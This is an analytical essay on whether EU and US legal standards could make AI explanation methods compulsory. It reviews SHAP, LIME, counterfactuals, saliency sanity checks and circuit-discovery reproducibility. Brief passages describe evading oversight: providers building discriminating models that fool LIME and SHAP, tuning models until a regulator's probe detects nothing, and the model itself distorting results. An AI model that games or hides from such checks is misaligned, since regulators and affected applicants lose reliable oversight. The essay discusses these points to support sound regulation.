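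The European Commission's *Article 8* page states that high-risk systems, such as the credit-scoring model, must meet the AI Act's requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the amended text, shows that the July 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged. In Kalkar's terms, the phrase is a hybrid, because "generally acknowledged" restores the requirement of general recognition that "state of the art" alone would remove.

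Article 8 most likely sets a standard close to the generally accepted rules. A provider would struggle to defend ignoring an explanation method that most of its competitors recognised as sound, but it would not have to try an experimental one. The article requires the provider to take the state of the art into account when it meets the Act's other requirements, such as transparency. It does not create a separate duty to run the best available analysis.

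In practice, standards committees will probably decide what counts as generally acknowledged. KAN cites the "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, in which the Commission assumes that harmonised standards (European standards written at its request) reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art". In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with binding law surrounding softer technical standards. Where no standard exists, the Commission's guide says manufacturers are expected to develop their own solutions from general engineering or scientific knowledge. A firm that sells credit models would then have to make its own case for its explanation method.

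The Code of Practice for the largest general-purpose models uses "state of the art" in a more demanding sense. The European Commission's text defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. If best practice were enough, the few competing providers that the Code covers could keep the standard low by all doing little.

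Schmitz raises a similar worry about IT security, where industry associations have an interest in seeing their existing practice approved. Such associations can be influential. One of them, TeleTrusT, published an updated guide to the state of the art in June 2025. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to the guide, although it is not legally binding.

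The difference between the Act and the Code matters most for a new method. Suppose one laboratory publishes a tool that finds hidden faults by reading activations, and its test results are convincing, but nobody else uses it yet. The firm that sells the credit model can wait, because the tool is not generally acknowledged. A language-model company that signed the Code cannot defend itself by saying that its rivals do not use the tool either.

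The company has other defences. The Code accepts a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, and recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The company must be able to justify its choice if the AI Office asks. It can also argue that the tool is too new to trust, because the Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to give results that hold outside the test setting. This requirement can conflict with the demand for advanced methods, because other researchers have had the least time to reproduce the newest ones.

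### General acceptance and reliability in American courts

For a century, American judges have considered the related question of whether a jury may hear evidence based on a scientific method. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted to use a test that inferred lying from changes in blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeal court refused because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use this standard. It resembles Kalkar's generally accepted rules, since the judge mainly has to find out what experts in the field think.

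In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test of general acceptance in federal courts, and that judges must assess reliability themselves. Two families had claimed that a morning sickness drug caused their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had excluded their experts, who had reanalyzed earlier studies in a way that the field did not generally accept. The Court suggested that judges consider several factors, none of them decisive: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. The appeals court then reconsidered the families' experts and excluded them under the new test too.

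Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, now also covers how the expert applied the method. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has expressly required the party calling the expert to show that the rule's requirements are more likely than not met, including that the expert reliably applied the method to the facts of the case. An analyst who had validated a probe on small language models would therefore need a further argument for relying on it for a large one.

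Daubert, like Kalkar's middle level, has the drawback that a non-specialist judge must settle a technical dispute. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, objected that the ruling might require judges to become "amateur scientists". A regulator with its own technical staff would be better placed to apply the factors.

### Why admitting a method differs from requiring it

A method that passed all these tests would not necessarily be fit for a mandate. A judge who admits expert evidence allows one party to use a method in one case, and the other party can cross-examine the expert and call its own. A mandate makes every provider use the method, usually with no opponent to challenge the result. A poor method would then give false assurance about every system the mandate covers, while the damage from admitting it in court may be limited to one verdict.

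A mandate may not always need a higher standard of proof than courts set for admitting evidence. The blood-pressure test in Frye was a forerunner of the polygraph, or lie detector. Most American courts still exclude or restrict polygraph evidence, yet US intelligence agencies require applicants to take a polygraph test. Whether this requirement is reasonable depends partly on what happens to applicants who fail.

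The US National Research Council worked through the numbers in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies, and a fairly accurate test set to catch 8 of the 10. The test would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. It would be absurd to dismiss everyone who failed, though an agency might use the result to decide whom to investigate further. (The council itself concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.)

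The same arithmetic applies to a search for hidden faults in AI models. If serious faults are rare, most alarms will be false, even with a good tool. This is tolerable if an alarm leads to another week of testing, but a rule that blocks a release after an alarm requires a far more accurate tool. A clean result needs separate scrutiny, because in this example the test misses two of the ten spies.

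### Acceptance by authority

In accounting, a method can become "generally accepted" without a survey of experts. Companies listed on American stock exchanges normally prepare their accounts under "generally accepted accounting principles", and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) presumes that accounts which depart from the required principles are misleading. A 2002 law lets the SEC recognise as generally accepted the principles set by a private body that meets certain conditions. The SEC recognises those of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose seven members decide by majority vote.

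General acceptance in accounting differs from scientific consensus because a standards board can end it by vote. For many years, American companies could pay staff in share options without deducting the full value from their profits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board tried to end this in the 1990s but retreated under pressure from companies and Congress. In December 2004 it made the deduction compulsory, and the old practice was no longer generally accepted, even though many companies still objected to the change.

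A similar body could decide that one attribution method, with fixed settings, is the accepted way to explain a refused loan. Providers could then no longer pick the method that makes their system look best, and regulators could compare one bank's filings with another's. These benefits would not require researchers to agree first.

But it would not make the explanations correct. Accounting principles are largely conventions, and much of the purpose of having every company deduct options in the same way is to let investors compare profits. The statement "your debts lowered your score more than anything else" is also a claim about what the model computed, and it can be false even if every bank uses the same method to produce it.

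### A checklist of maturity

Together, these tests suggest what a legislator should ask about an interpretability method before making it compulsory. No single test contains every item in the table, and the right-hand column gives only the closest precedent for each.

| Requirement | What its supporters should be able to show | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A defined question | What the method is supposed to find out, and what would count as a wrong answer | Daubert: the evidence must bear on the issue in dispute |
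| A written procedure | Steps, data and settings that a stranger could follow | Daubert: standards that control the method's use |
| A known error rate | How often it misses something real and how often it reports something false | Daubert |
| Agreement between analysts | Separate teams reach the same finding about the same model | Code of Practice: reproducible results |
| Validity on the class of system | Tests on models of the kind and size that the rule covers | Rule 702: reliable application to the case |
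| Resistance to manipulation | Results that hold up when the provider, or the model itself, would benefit from distorting them | Code of Practice: precautions against deception by the model |
| Enough qualified people | Analysts available to do the work and others to check it | Machinery guide: general availability on the market |

A legal test has to specify the question a method must answer first, because the other requirements depend on it. For example, nobody can measure an error rate without knowing what counts as an error. If the method is meant to find hidden faults, one team can plant some in a model and count how many another team finds, although this may overstate how well the method works if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. The right answer is less clear if the method is meant to explain why a model refused a loan. If the model refused an applicant because her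 debts were high for someone so new in her job, two analysts could give different weights to her debts and her short time in the job without either making a mistake. The law would have to define "main reason" before anyone could score the method.

Some requirements conflict because a detailed written procedure helps analysts agree but also shows a provider exactly what it has to satisfy. A company that knows which probe the regulator will use can adjust its model until the probe detects nothing, even if the fault remains. The regulator could publish the procedure but keep some test cases secret, as examiners do.

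The number of qualified people limits how many systems a mandate can cover. The Code's indicative qualifications for evaluators include a relevant doctorate, a published and peer-reviewed evaluation method, or three years' work in the field, or equivalent experience if the field is new. If a company searches early for an outside evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This arrangement may work for the few companies under the Code, but a rule for every credit and recruitment model in Europe would need a method that many more people can run.

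### Two cases that general acceptance handles badly

A popular method can be unreliable. For decades, FBI chemists measured trace elements in the lead of bullets from crime scenes. If these matched the trace elements in a suspect's bullets, an examiner might tell the jury that both probably came from the same box, and many courts accepted this testimony. In 2004 the National Research Council found that the chemistry was sound but didn't support that conclusion, because a single batch of lead could yield anything from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets with the same composition. The FBI stopped using the technique the next year.

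The method had seemed generally accepted partly because courts regarded its practitioners as the relevant field. An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Many data scientists use attribution tools, and a survey of them might well find that most approve. A survey of the researchers who test these tools could turn out differently, since some of them have found that the tools produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A legislator has to decide whose acceptance counts before it can rely on "general acceptance".

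Long use is also weaker evidence for explanation methods than for engineering methods. When builders follow a bad rule, walls crack and the profession eventually notices, but if a bank gives an applicant a false reason for refusing her a loan, she and the bank will probably never find out. Thousands of lenders could use a bad explanation method for years without discovering its faults. Experience would count for more if someone regularly changed the model's inputs and checked whether the results matched the explanations.

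A method can also be reliable but known to few people, such as one developed inside a single AI company. It would not qualify under Frye or the generally accepted rules, however good the evidence for it. Under Kalkar's strictest level, it would count like any other tested finding. A federal judge could admit it under Daubert, though the lack of wider support would count against it.

A mandate is also hard to apply when one company keeps its tool secret, because its competitors can hardly use it. Schmitz suggests that a proprietary tool may not be "available" in the strict sense if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. A legislator could still require the inventor to use the tool on its own models, but that would penalise the company for inventing it and might discourage others from developing such tools.

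A fairer rule might make the method compulsory for everyone once its inventor has published it and outside teams have tested it successfully, even if most of the field has not yet adopted it. Someone would have to organise and pay for the tests, since competitors have little reason to validate a method that would create more work for them.

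## Methods that explain single decisions

A provider that has to explain a refused loan will probably use feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the result, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the result. Both methods let the provider keep a model that nobody can interpret directly. The alternative is to require a model simple enough to interpret directly.

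### Dividing a risk score between income and postcode

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to a model's inputs. An analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

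Suppose a credit model uses only income and postcode to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay, and the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.45. The model estimates one applicant's risk at 0.80. To see what her postcode contributed, an analyst replaces it with the postcode of a reference applicant (the "baseline"), whose risk is 0.30. Deleting the postcode usually wouldn't work, because most models need a value for every input. The model gives 0.50 for her income with the reference postcode, and 0.40 for the reference income with her postcode.

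If the analyst adds her income first, the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.50, an increase of 0.20. If the analyst adds it after her postcode, the risk rises from 0.40 to 0.80, an increase of 0.40. Income's share is the average of the two increases, 0.30. Postcode raises the risk by 0.10 when added first and by 0.30 when added second, so its share is 0.20. The two shares add up to the 0.50 gap between her risk and the reference applicant's, and the bank would tell her that income was the main reason.

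For any number of inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. v(S) is the model's output when it has the applicant's own values only for the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, so with two inputs it is always one half. With 40 inputs, each input has more than 500 billion such groups, so analysts usually estimate the shares from a sample.

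Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with a theorem showing that only Shapley's formula satisfies three requirements. The shares must add up to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must never fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the theorem doesn't specify the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the shares. Suppose a second analyst picks a reference applicant who earns less than the first one but lives in a district that the model considers safer. This person's risk is also 0.30.

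| What the model receives from the refused applicant | Risk with first baseline | Risk with second baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Income's share** | **0.30** | **0.125** |
| **Postcode's share** | **0.20** | **0.375** |

The model, the applicant and the decision are the same, but the main reason is now her postcode. This matters if the regulator suspects that postcode stands in for ethnicity. Neither analyst has made a mistake, because each compared her score with a different person's. The two American scorecard methods can disagree for the same reason. In practice, analysts often average over many past applicants instead of using one, but they still have to decide whether to include everyone or only those the bank accepted.

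They also have to decide how to fill the gaps when inputs are related. Combining her income with a randomly chosen postcode may produce an applicant who is unlikely to exist. An analyst can instead draw postcodes only from people with similar incomes. But then, according to work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), an input the model ignores can receive a large share because it carries information about one the model uses. A model that never uses an applicant's sex might therefore appear to rely on it. A law that made SHAP compulsory would have to specify both the baseline and the way of filling gaps.

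### Approximating the model near one applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. For the credit model, the analyst creates several thousand altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. The analyst then fits a weighted sum with few terms to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and reports the sum's weights as the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model that minimises the sum of its mismatch with the credit model near the applicant and a penalty for complexity.

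Ribeiro and colleagues showed that explaining single decisions can expose a bad model. They examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them labelled "Atheism". They also warned that a short weighted sum of features may not approximate the model faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and suggested giving users an estimate of the fit. A regulator could require that estimate with every explanation, though the analyst would still choose how close an altered copy of the case must be to the original to count.

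Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The analyst measures how sensitive the output is to each input at every step, averages these sensitivities across the steps, and multiplies each average by the difference between that input's actual and baseline values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, acknowledges that it does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. The paper's claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties did not hold. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report counterexamples found by other researchers in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), and supply four sets of conditions under which the method is unique. A uniqueness theorem therefore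 gives a regulator little reason to prefer a method unless the theorem's conditions match what the applicant needs to know.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the application that would have produced a different decision, rather than dividing up the score. An example is "you would have got the loan with 1,000 euros less debt". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them, and get a better result next time. The EU's highest court suggested a similar kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

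The two baselines in the credit example also supply two counterfactuals. The bank would accept the refused woman if she had the first reference applicant's income, which would make her risk 0.40, or if she lived in the second reference applicant's district, which would make it 0.35. Anyone who can run the model can check both counterfactuals by entering the altered application, whereas attribution scores have no equally simple check.

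The bank must choose which counterfactual to give the applicant. A pay rise and a house move have no common unit, so which change is "smallest" depends on how the analyst measures distance. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that the easiest change also differs from person to person, and argues that counterfactuals generally don't suffice for important decisions. A bank could partly answer this objection by offering several counterfactuals or by letting applicants try out changes themselves. It could also choose a true but harmless counterfactual about income and never mention that a different postcode would have been enough.

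### How researchers tested the methods

By the late 2010s, companies had many attribution methods but little evidence about which ones worked. For images, these methods produce "saliency maps", which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced the model's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of what a model has learned should change if that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

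Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the scores for and against the classification no longer matched the originals. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible. An inspector who judges explanations by eye could therefore approve an explanation of a model that has learned nothing useful.

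*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend partly on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The paper did not dispute that a method which ignores the model is useless for explaining it. But a rule requiring this check would also have to specify the test images, or a provider could choose images on which its method passes.

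These experiments assumed an honest provider. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a model that discriminates by race or gender while LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations of it. A clean attribution report from the provider is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate, and a regulator would also need to compare the model's decisions on real applicants from different groups. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make the two methods resist such deception. Even if it succeeds against the original attack, a dishonest provider could look for another, so the regulator would still need to compare real decisions.

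Honest analysts can also reach different results if they use different methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 American defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs compared with seven in the COMPAS data.

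The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP measures a difference from a baseline. But the bank needs to give the applicant one set of reasons. In a separate survey, 86 per cent of responses showed practitioners either choosing by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would make filings more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the agreed explanation is correct.

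Applicants often want to know what to change, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show whether a small change would help. Suppose the refused applicant earns 30,000 euros, the reference applicant earns 60,000, and income accounts for the whole difference in risk. SHAP gives income a share of 0.50, which suggests that earning more would help. Yet the risk might rise between 30,000 and 35,000 before it falls, so a small pay rise would hurt her chances. Neither method can detect this because its scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from her current income.

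The theorem covers every method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline ("completeness") and which scores each input separately when the model doesn't combine inputs ("linearity"). For a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, specificity can be no higher than one minus sensitivity, so in the worst case a test based on these scores is no better than random guessing. For example, if a test is sure to recognise 90 per cent of models in which more income raises the risk, in the worst case it will also wrongly flag at least 90 per cent of those in which more income lowers it.

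Real models might not behave as badly as the worst case, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. These results are stronger evidence against using SHAP to advise an applicant than against using it to describe how her score differs from a baseline, which SHAP does by construction.

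Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to test the model directly. If its output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs can establish whether it is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. That is practical for a credit model, since in 2016 LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to produce an explanation from 5,000 runs of a fairly large model. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that the analyst varies together, so this approach suits a narrow question better than a general search.

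Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are closely related, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and free of ties all at once. Related inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, can substitute for each other, so when a bank retrains its model, the new model may be equally good but rely on them in the opposite order. A ranking that is faithful to both models must then change. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

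They propose training at least 25 models that differ only in their random starting point and averaging the SHAP results. This reduces reversals to below 1 per cent and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. However, the average describes the whole group of models, and only one of them refused the applicant. It therefore may not satisfy the European court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". The bank could solve this by basing its decision on the average score of all the models, since Shapley's formula would then give exactly the average of their SHAP results.

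### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Despite these results, engineers have to choose a method. The appliedAI Institute's *Explainability*, a guide for companies, suggests that using available packages, such as those for SHAP and LIME, could count as best practice. If enough providers follow such advice, the methods could become part of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" without overcoming the weaknesses described above.

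Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to make the choice of method more systematic. They first translated each explanation duty into technical properties. For example, they read Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, as requiring that the explanation name all the inputs that mattered and no others, stay stable under small changes, and be short. They gave a weight of 1 to mandatory properties, 0.75 to preferable ones, and 0.5 to partly required ones, such as resistance to manipulation under Article 86.

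The researchers then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. A formula combines the ratings into scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, then averages the three scores. Methods that explain only single cases are not eligible for Annex IV, which calls for a general description of the system.

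SHAP scored highest for every provision, with overall scores of 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, 0.80 for Article 86 and 0.76 for Annex IV. Under Article 86, it scored 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, followed with 0.68 overall for that article, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with SHAP, scored 0.67.

The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking did not change. But they did not vary their ratings of the methods, which matter more. SHAP's lead under Article 86 depends on two perfect ratings for faithfulness, one of them for missing no relevant input. That rating is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that an input with a share of zero can still affect the output. If both ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's total would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would come first.

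The legal half of the mapping is also open to dispute. Article 86 mentions neither stability nor manipulation. Inferring these requirements from its purpose is sensible, but another lawyer might infer different ones. Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods they rated. The scores cannot show whether SHAP is good enough, because the best of ten inadequate methods would also come first. They are most useful for giving regulators and engineers a list of properties to debate.

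### Requiring a model simple enough to read

The comparison left out models that need no separate explanation, which Rudin considers the right choice for important decisions. Her main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. An explanation can also predict the output correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a simple imitation of a crime-prediction model might use race, while the original uses age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

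This argument works best against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. Exact Shapley values are calculated from the model's own outputs and are correct, but they may not measure what the applicant wants to know.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors and whose workings are a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS predicted arrests about as accurately as a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. A program found these rules by minimising the proportion of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

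She proposes two possible mandates. One would ban an unreadable model for certain important decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require companies to report how accurate a readable alternative is, so others can judge whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. Either could apply to a credit-scoring model before a bank uses it, and nobody would have to prove that an attribution method works.

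Sources disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Gyevnar and colleagues write that they usually are, and the appliedAI Institute says that unreadable models are sometimes more accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. She limits her strongest claim to tables of meaningful data, such as income and debts, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data is carefully prepared. In her work on power failures in New York, the difference between algorithms was at most 1 per cent, and understanding the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

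If a complex credit model is right half a percentage point more often than a readable one, a bank with a million applicants will misjudge 5,000 fewer of them. A ban would therefore have to define "equally well". The reporting duty avoids that problem and would produce evidence on the disputed question, one model at a time. But a company that wants to keep its complex model has little reason to build a good readable alternative, so someone else would need access to the same data to try.

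Even with a readable model, people could still dispute the reasons for a decision. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's Shapley share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The share therefore depends on which group the analyst uses to calculate the average. However, the bank could show the applicant the full calculation, and she could work out what would have changed the result.

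Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, but argues that designers can build some in without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps of which patches mattered changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passed the kind of test that Guided Backpropagation had failed. A doctor using such a model could see which parts of a scan counted towards a diagnosis, but not necessarily what the model had recognised in them.

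No known list of rules can do what a large language model does. OpenAI's readable circuit for closing quotation marks came from a small model built for research. A recruitment firm could use a language model only to extract facts from a CV, such as years of experience, and then rank candidates with a short points system. People could follow the ranking and check the extracted facts against the CV, but if the language model overlooked a qualification, the points system would not show why.

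## Tracing circuits and whether two analysts would agree

A provider has to look inside a large language model to explain how it works. Circuit discovery, the search for the components that carry out a particular behaviour, has the most developed tools for this. A provider might put the resulting circuit in its technical file as an account of the model's "general logic". The authority would then need to know whether another competent analyst, using the same model and tools, would have found the same circuit.

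### How an analyst finds a circuit

Each layer of a language model like GPT-2 contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so an analyst can draw the model as a diagram of connected components. A circuit is a small part of this diagram. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 connections.

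Researchers often practise on a task called indirect object identification. Given the words "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". To find the components responsible, an analyst uses activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the analyst saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the sentence is changed to remove the clue. For example, it might end "Anna gave a bag to", so that "Tom" is now the more likely continuation. In the third run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the analyst replaces one component's activation with the saved clean one and lets the rest of the computation continue. If this makes "Anna" more likely again, that component probably matters.

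The patching score of component k measures how far the model moves back:

score(k) = m(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − m(corrupted run)

Here m is a metric the analyst chooses, such as the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". Suppose this difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to 0. The head's score is 3, so patching it restores half of the lost behaviour. The analyst repeats this for every component or connection and keeps those that score above a threshold.

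An analyst can also do the reverse and copy a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, while the first version tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. The results can differ because other components sometimes compensate for a damaged one. Patching tens of thousands of connections one at a time is slow, so many analysts estimate each connection's effect from gradients instead. Others use a program that repeatedly deletes the connections with the least effect.

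Finally, the analyst checks the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals from everything outside it and comparing the output with the full model's. Lan and colleagues add that a high patching score for each component doesn't make a circuit well defined. The analyst should also confirm that removing any one component makes the circuit perform worse.

Two analysts can follow this procedure correctly and still make different choices. They may use different sentences, corrupt them differently, or pick different metrics, thresholds or search methods. They may also replace the signals they remove with zeros, averages, or values from another prompt.

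### What one choice can change

Whether a group of neurons seems to matter at all can depend on the value used to replace their activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. The result also held for rephrased and new questions, so it was good evidence by the usual standards.

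Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depended on that constant signal, but nothing suggested it carried information about Paris or any other city. An analyst who used zeros might have identified these neurons as the mechanism for recalling capitals, while one who used values from other questions would have left them out.

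Better search methods would not solve this problem if analysts cannot recognise the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. In a separate experiment, the researchers edited known circuits for a task that involves choosing a later year. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when scores were based on values from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were based on zeros.

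According to the researchers, replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes what the circuit's own components receive, so the score partly measures how well the circuit copes with conditions that don't occur in normal use. When they restored some of the normal signals, 96 of 100 selected wrong rankings reversed. But their measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it doesn't independently show what the intact model does.

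### One model analyzed in 15,840 ways

Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, measured how much such choices together affect a regulatory filing. The study used GPT-2 small and the name task above, and varied seven kinds of choice in combination, with every option taken from published software. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise.

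The plan contained 18,480 combinations, or "specifications". One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time because of an error in the published software, which left 15,840. The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit for 8,279 of these. The remaining 7,561 each produced one.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the sort that a provider might file under Annex IV. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The program produced nine different statements about the same model doing the same task. The most common, produced for 41.1 per cent of circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, placed it in a few components in the late layers. An inspector who wanted to monitor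 the behaviour would start at opposite ends of the model depending on which of these two statements the provider filed.

Mahale summarised the disagreement with a "flip rate", the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If N specifications produce statements and nᵢ of them produce statement i, then:

flip rate = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The sum counts the pairs that agree. In this study the flip rate was 73.2 per cent.

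A regulator also needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a filing. Under Mahale's proposed test, "filability", a filing passes if the most common statement's share of the specifications is at least 1 minus the tolerance, the share of dissent that the regulator will accept. At tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the most common statement would have needed 95, 90 and 80 per cent of the specifications, but it had 41.1 per cent. The simplest explanation for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, also fell short of all three thresholds, at 72.9 per cent.

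The flip rate and the filability test can give different results on the same evidence. Suppose eight of ten analysts file statement A and two file statement B. A's share is 80 per cent, so the filing passes the filability test at a 20 per cent tolerance. But ten analysts form 45 pairs, and 16 (eight times two) disagree, which is a flip rate of 36 per cent. Mahale's plan counted a flip rate above 20 per cent as unstable, so the same filing would fail the study's other test. A regulator would have to decide whether it wants most analysts to agree with the filing or any two analysts to agree with each other.

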